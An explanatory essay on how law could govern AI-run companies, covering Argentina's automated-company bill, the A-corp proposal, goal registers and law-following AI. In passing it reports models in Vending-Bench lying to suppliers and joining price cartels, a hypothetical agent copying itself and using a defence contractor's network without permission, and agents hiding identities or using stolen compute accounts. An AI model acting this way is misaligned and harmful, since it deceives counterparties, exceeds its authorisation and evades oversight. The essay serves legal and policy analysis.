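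Investors in an ordinary Argentine company already have limited liability, whatever software the company uses, so Article 14 mainly offers them certainty. That certainty may have some value. One lawyer told CNA that she had received more than a dozen inquiries, although the president's office said that no company or investment was yet connected to the bill. Limited liability did encourage people to invest in dangerous voyages, but the Dutch East India Company also fought wars and ruled colonies, so it is a poor example for reassuring people about corporate power.

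The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan within days. He warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to our financial, economic and political systems, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. An AI agent can already trade or send emails through somebody's account, but a company can also own buildings, borrow money and sue, and it can keep doing so long after its founder has lost interest. How much of this power would pass to the AI depends on whether a person could still overrule it, which Article 14 leaves unclear.

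Harari's concern is more convincing than one official reassurance. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the country's main company registry, told senators that a protocol is amoral and commits a crime only if somebody programs it to. He was discussing decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on blockchain programs and which the bill would also recognise. His argument doesn't apply to AI agents, because the models in Vending-Bench lied to their suppliers without being programmed to.

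### What happened in the Senate

A Senate committee began work on the bill on 24 June. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* reports that the government was making concessions by 19 August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, either a human or a legal entity.

The second option would have left a large gap, because a legal entity could be another automated company. Later in August, El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reported that Sturzenegger had helped to draft an agreement to require identifiable humans.

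The promised text had not appeared by mid-September, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. More than 30 organisations asked Bullrich to delete Article 14 and the chapter on decentralised organisations. They argued that final responsibility in Argentina always rests with a person or a legal entity, and that the bill would make it less clear who is responsible.

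Sturzenegger based the bill on an academic proposal in which Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic, suggested supervisory bodies, insurance, an off-switch and a committee of humans who would share liability. El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) reports that the bill specifies none of these safeguards. The bill was still in committee in late September, and it does not appear among the measures in Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II* (2026), an account of the Senate's long session on 26 November.

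### A named person, or no limited liability

A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, would also allow automated companies with limited liability, but on stricter terms. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would require each company to have a compliance officer, a human living in Argentina who answers for the system's lawful operation and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers.

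If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the owners begin to lose their limited liability. Suppose the vending company's compliance officer resigns on 1 March and nobody has replaced her by May, when a bad batch of sandwiches causes $2 million of harm. If the company has only $1 million, administrators and shareholders who had accepted the vacancy would be personally liable for the rest. Appointing a new officer would restore limited liability for later debts but not for the debt from the sandwiches.

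This is a clever use of limited liability, because it gives the owners a reason to enforce the rule themselves. But it doesn't guarantee that the officer does anything useful. The rule would still let one person serve 500 companies, although having to answer for all 500 systems should make the job less attractive to someone who lends their name for a small fee.

The bill would also require companies to name their beneficial owners, tracing ownership through every layer of other companies. Anyone with more than 10% of the capital or votes would count as a beneficial owner. An application to register would be incomplete without those names, so two LLCs that own each other could not honestly complete one.

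All automated companies would have to keep records that let an investigator reconstruct important decisions, and larger or riskier ones would also need insurance. Companies could choose to list their most critical AI systems on a register. In return, a court would presume that the compliance officer had been careful unless somebody proved otherwise. That might persuade companies to register, but it could also protect an officer who registered the systems and then stopped paying attention to them.

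### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it.

They believe the law's hardest task will often be identifying which AI caused the harm. In their opening story, someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents from other developers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the change.

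Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human, much as banking rules tie each account to a known customer. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents by their goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that did wrong. They think thin identity is not enough, because owners can't watch everything. When a shop employee does wrong, the law can hold the employer responsible and also punish the employee, who knew the plan and could have dropped it. They want the law to be able to do something similar with owners and their AI agents.

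For the vending chain, it would work like this:

1. The food distributor's human owners form an A-corp. The state records who they are and issues a secure digital key.
2. The owners give the key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the law allows the company to do.
3. The manager passes on narrower permissions. A purchasing agent might be able to sign orders of up to $5,000.
4. A wholesaler checks the key before it accepts an order. Without the key, the company has legally done nothing.

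Arbel and his co-authors point out that the cryptography already protects every bank transfer. They expect many companies to want the key, because a wholesaler would prefer a customer it can sue. They would still make registration compulsory in areas such as finance and healthcare.

Critics object that Argentina's Article 14 is "a label, not a leash". The objection is slightly unfair because the Argentine draft would put companies in a public register and, for most of them, publish the names of shareholders and administrators. But those shareholders may be other companies. The register also would not link a particular agent to the company that deployed it, so someone who lost money to an anonymous agent would still not know whom to sue.

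### Would owning assets discipline an AI?

The A-corp proposal relies on what Arbel and his co-authors call the resource constraint thesis, the idea that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all computing power, whatever its goals. If the A-corp holds these resources and they can be legally confiscated, the AI has a reason to obey the law even if obeying it is not one of its goals.

Suppose the vending company's AI could make $200,000 by joining a price cartel, and the fine would be $600,000. If the authorities have a one-in-two chance of catching the cartel and tracing it to the company, the expected fine is $300,000 and the AI should refuse. If agents hide their identities so well that the chance falls to one in four, the expected fine is $150,000 and joining is profitable on average. The AI would break even at a chance of one in three. Better identification could therefore improve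 an AI's conduct without changing the fine.

The AI manager would also have a reason to watch its subordinates, since a rogue purchasing agent could waste the company's money or get it fined. A-corps that chose their agents badly would run out of money and close. Arbel and his co-authors expect the surviving A-corps to eventually behave like single agents with stable goals, however many AI systems they contain.

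But AI agents don't stay the same for long. If the vending company's AI joins the cartel in February and the developer replaces the model in June, the model that made the decision will be gone when the fine arrives in December. On this account, the company is the agent that lasts, and each manager will try to hand over only to others that share its goals. However, an AI manager doesn't choose its successor when a developer updates the model, and the new model may not share its goals.

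The manager's instructions matter as well. A fine in the thirteenth month would not affect a model's score in the year-long Vending-Bench, for example.

Human companies also change managers, but fines still have some effect on them because the owners lose money and look for better managers. The same would probably be true of A-corps. If so, fines would work much more through the human owners than through the AI's own incentive to keep its assets.

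Selection also rewards companies for being well organised, whether or not their goals are good. An A-corp that efficiently pursued a harmful but profitable goal would survive as long as its fines stayed smaller than its profits.

The key would be least useful against deliberate wrongdoing, because an agent has to show it to buy sandwiches but not to break into a wholesaler's computer. Arbel and his co-authors would reply that the agent still needs computing power, which a registered company must own or rent. This works if the firms that rent out computers demand a key from every customer, but an agent that could use a stolen account would avoid the check.

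### Registering the goal, or building in the law

Armour and Eidenmueller would require self-driving companies to register their goals and keep them within a permitted range. An inspector could then compare what the vending company did with what its owners had asked for. A chief executive who wanted to put this year's profit above everything else would have to register that goal.

Most harmful conduct would not show up in such a register, though. The models that formed cartels in Vending-Bench had the ordinary goal of making money, which any register that allowed business would have to permit.

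The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has suggested registering the agents themselves. This could give each agent a "thin identity", a link to whoever deployed it. The register would be hard to keep up to date, because an agent can make 17 copies of itself for a 20-minute job. Registering the company and holding it responsible for every copy would be simpler.

*How to Count AIs* also cites *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, which proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. If the vending company's AI were designed this way, it would refuse to join the cartel even if the owners ordered it to and nobody was likely to find out. That would partly make up for the lack of human employees who might refuse.

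Training can apparently achieve part of this. In Andon's tests, Opus 5.5 refused to join the kind of cartels that Opus 5 had joined, although it still lied to suppliers. Some laws are unclear even to lawyers, so an agent would have to decide when to stop and ask. The developer would need to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

### When a company can choose its country

Suppose Ohio bans AI managers, and the vending company re-forms as an LLC in another state but keeps its machines in Ohio's hospitals. The other state's law would normally govern the company's management, so Ohio's ban might not apply. The company would find it harder to avoid Ohio's rules on harm and oversight, because an Ohio court could apply them to an injury in an Ohio hospital wherever the company was registered.

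Argentina is competing to attract companies. The official who spoke to elDiarioAR named Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands as precedents, and the bill would let companies settle their internal disputes under foreign law. Each safeguard that Argentina's senators add could send some founders elsewhere. The risk may be modest for now, since a law alone doesn't attract many businesses. An investor in AI start-ups told CNA that it mattered more whether talented people moved to Argentina.

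The A-corp has the same problem if a country sells keys to anyone who pays. Banks, wholesalers and computing firms would have to reject keys from registers that didn't check for human owners. A register of goals would need similar recognition rules, or a company could register a vague goal abroad. Law-following AI would be less exposed to this problem because the developer builds the restraint into the model, where it stays if the company moves. But a founder could avoid the restraint by retraining an open model.

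Argentina's lower-house bill has the most promising answer to relocation, although its rules on this cover only decentralised organisations. Any such organisation whose activity has effects in Argentina would have to name a human contact who lives there, and one that didn't identify its beneficial owners would lose limited liability. If an organisation stayed anonymous, whoever ran it in practice or profited from it would be liable without limit. The bill would also let Argentine judges ignore a choice of foreign law made to avoid paying creditors.

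A government could apply the same rule to every AI-run company that does business in its territory. The vending company would then need a local person to answer for it before it could put a machine in a hospital, even if it was registered in the Cayman Islands. The rule would be much harder to enforce against an online business with no machines to seize, unless banks and payment companies refused to deal with it.
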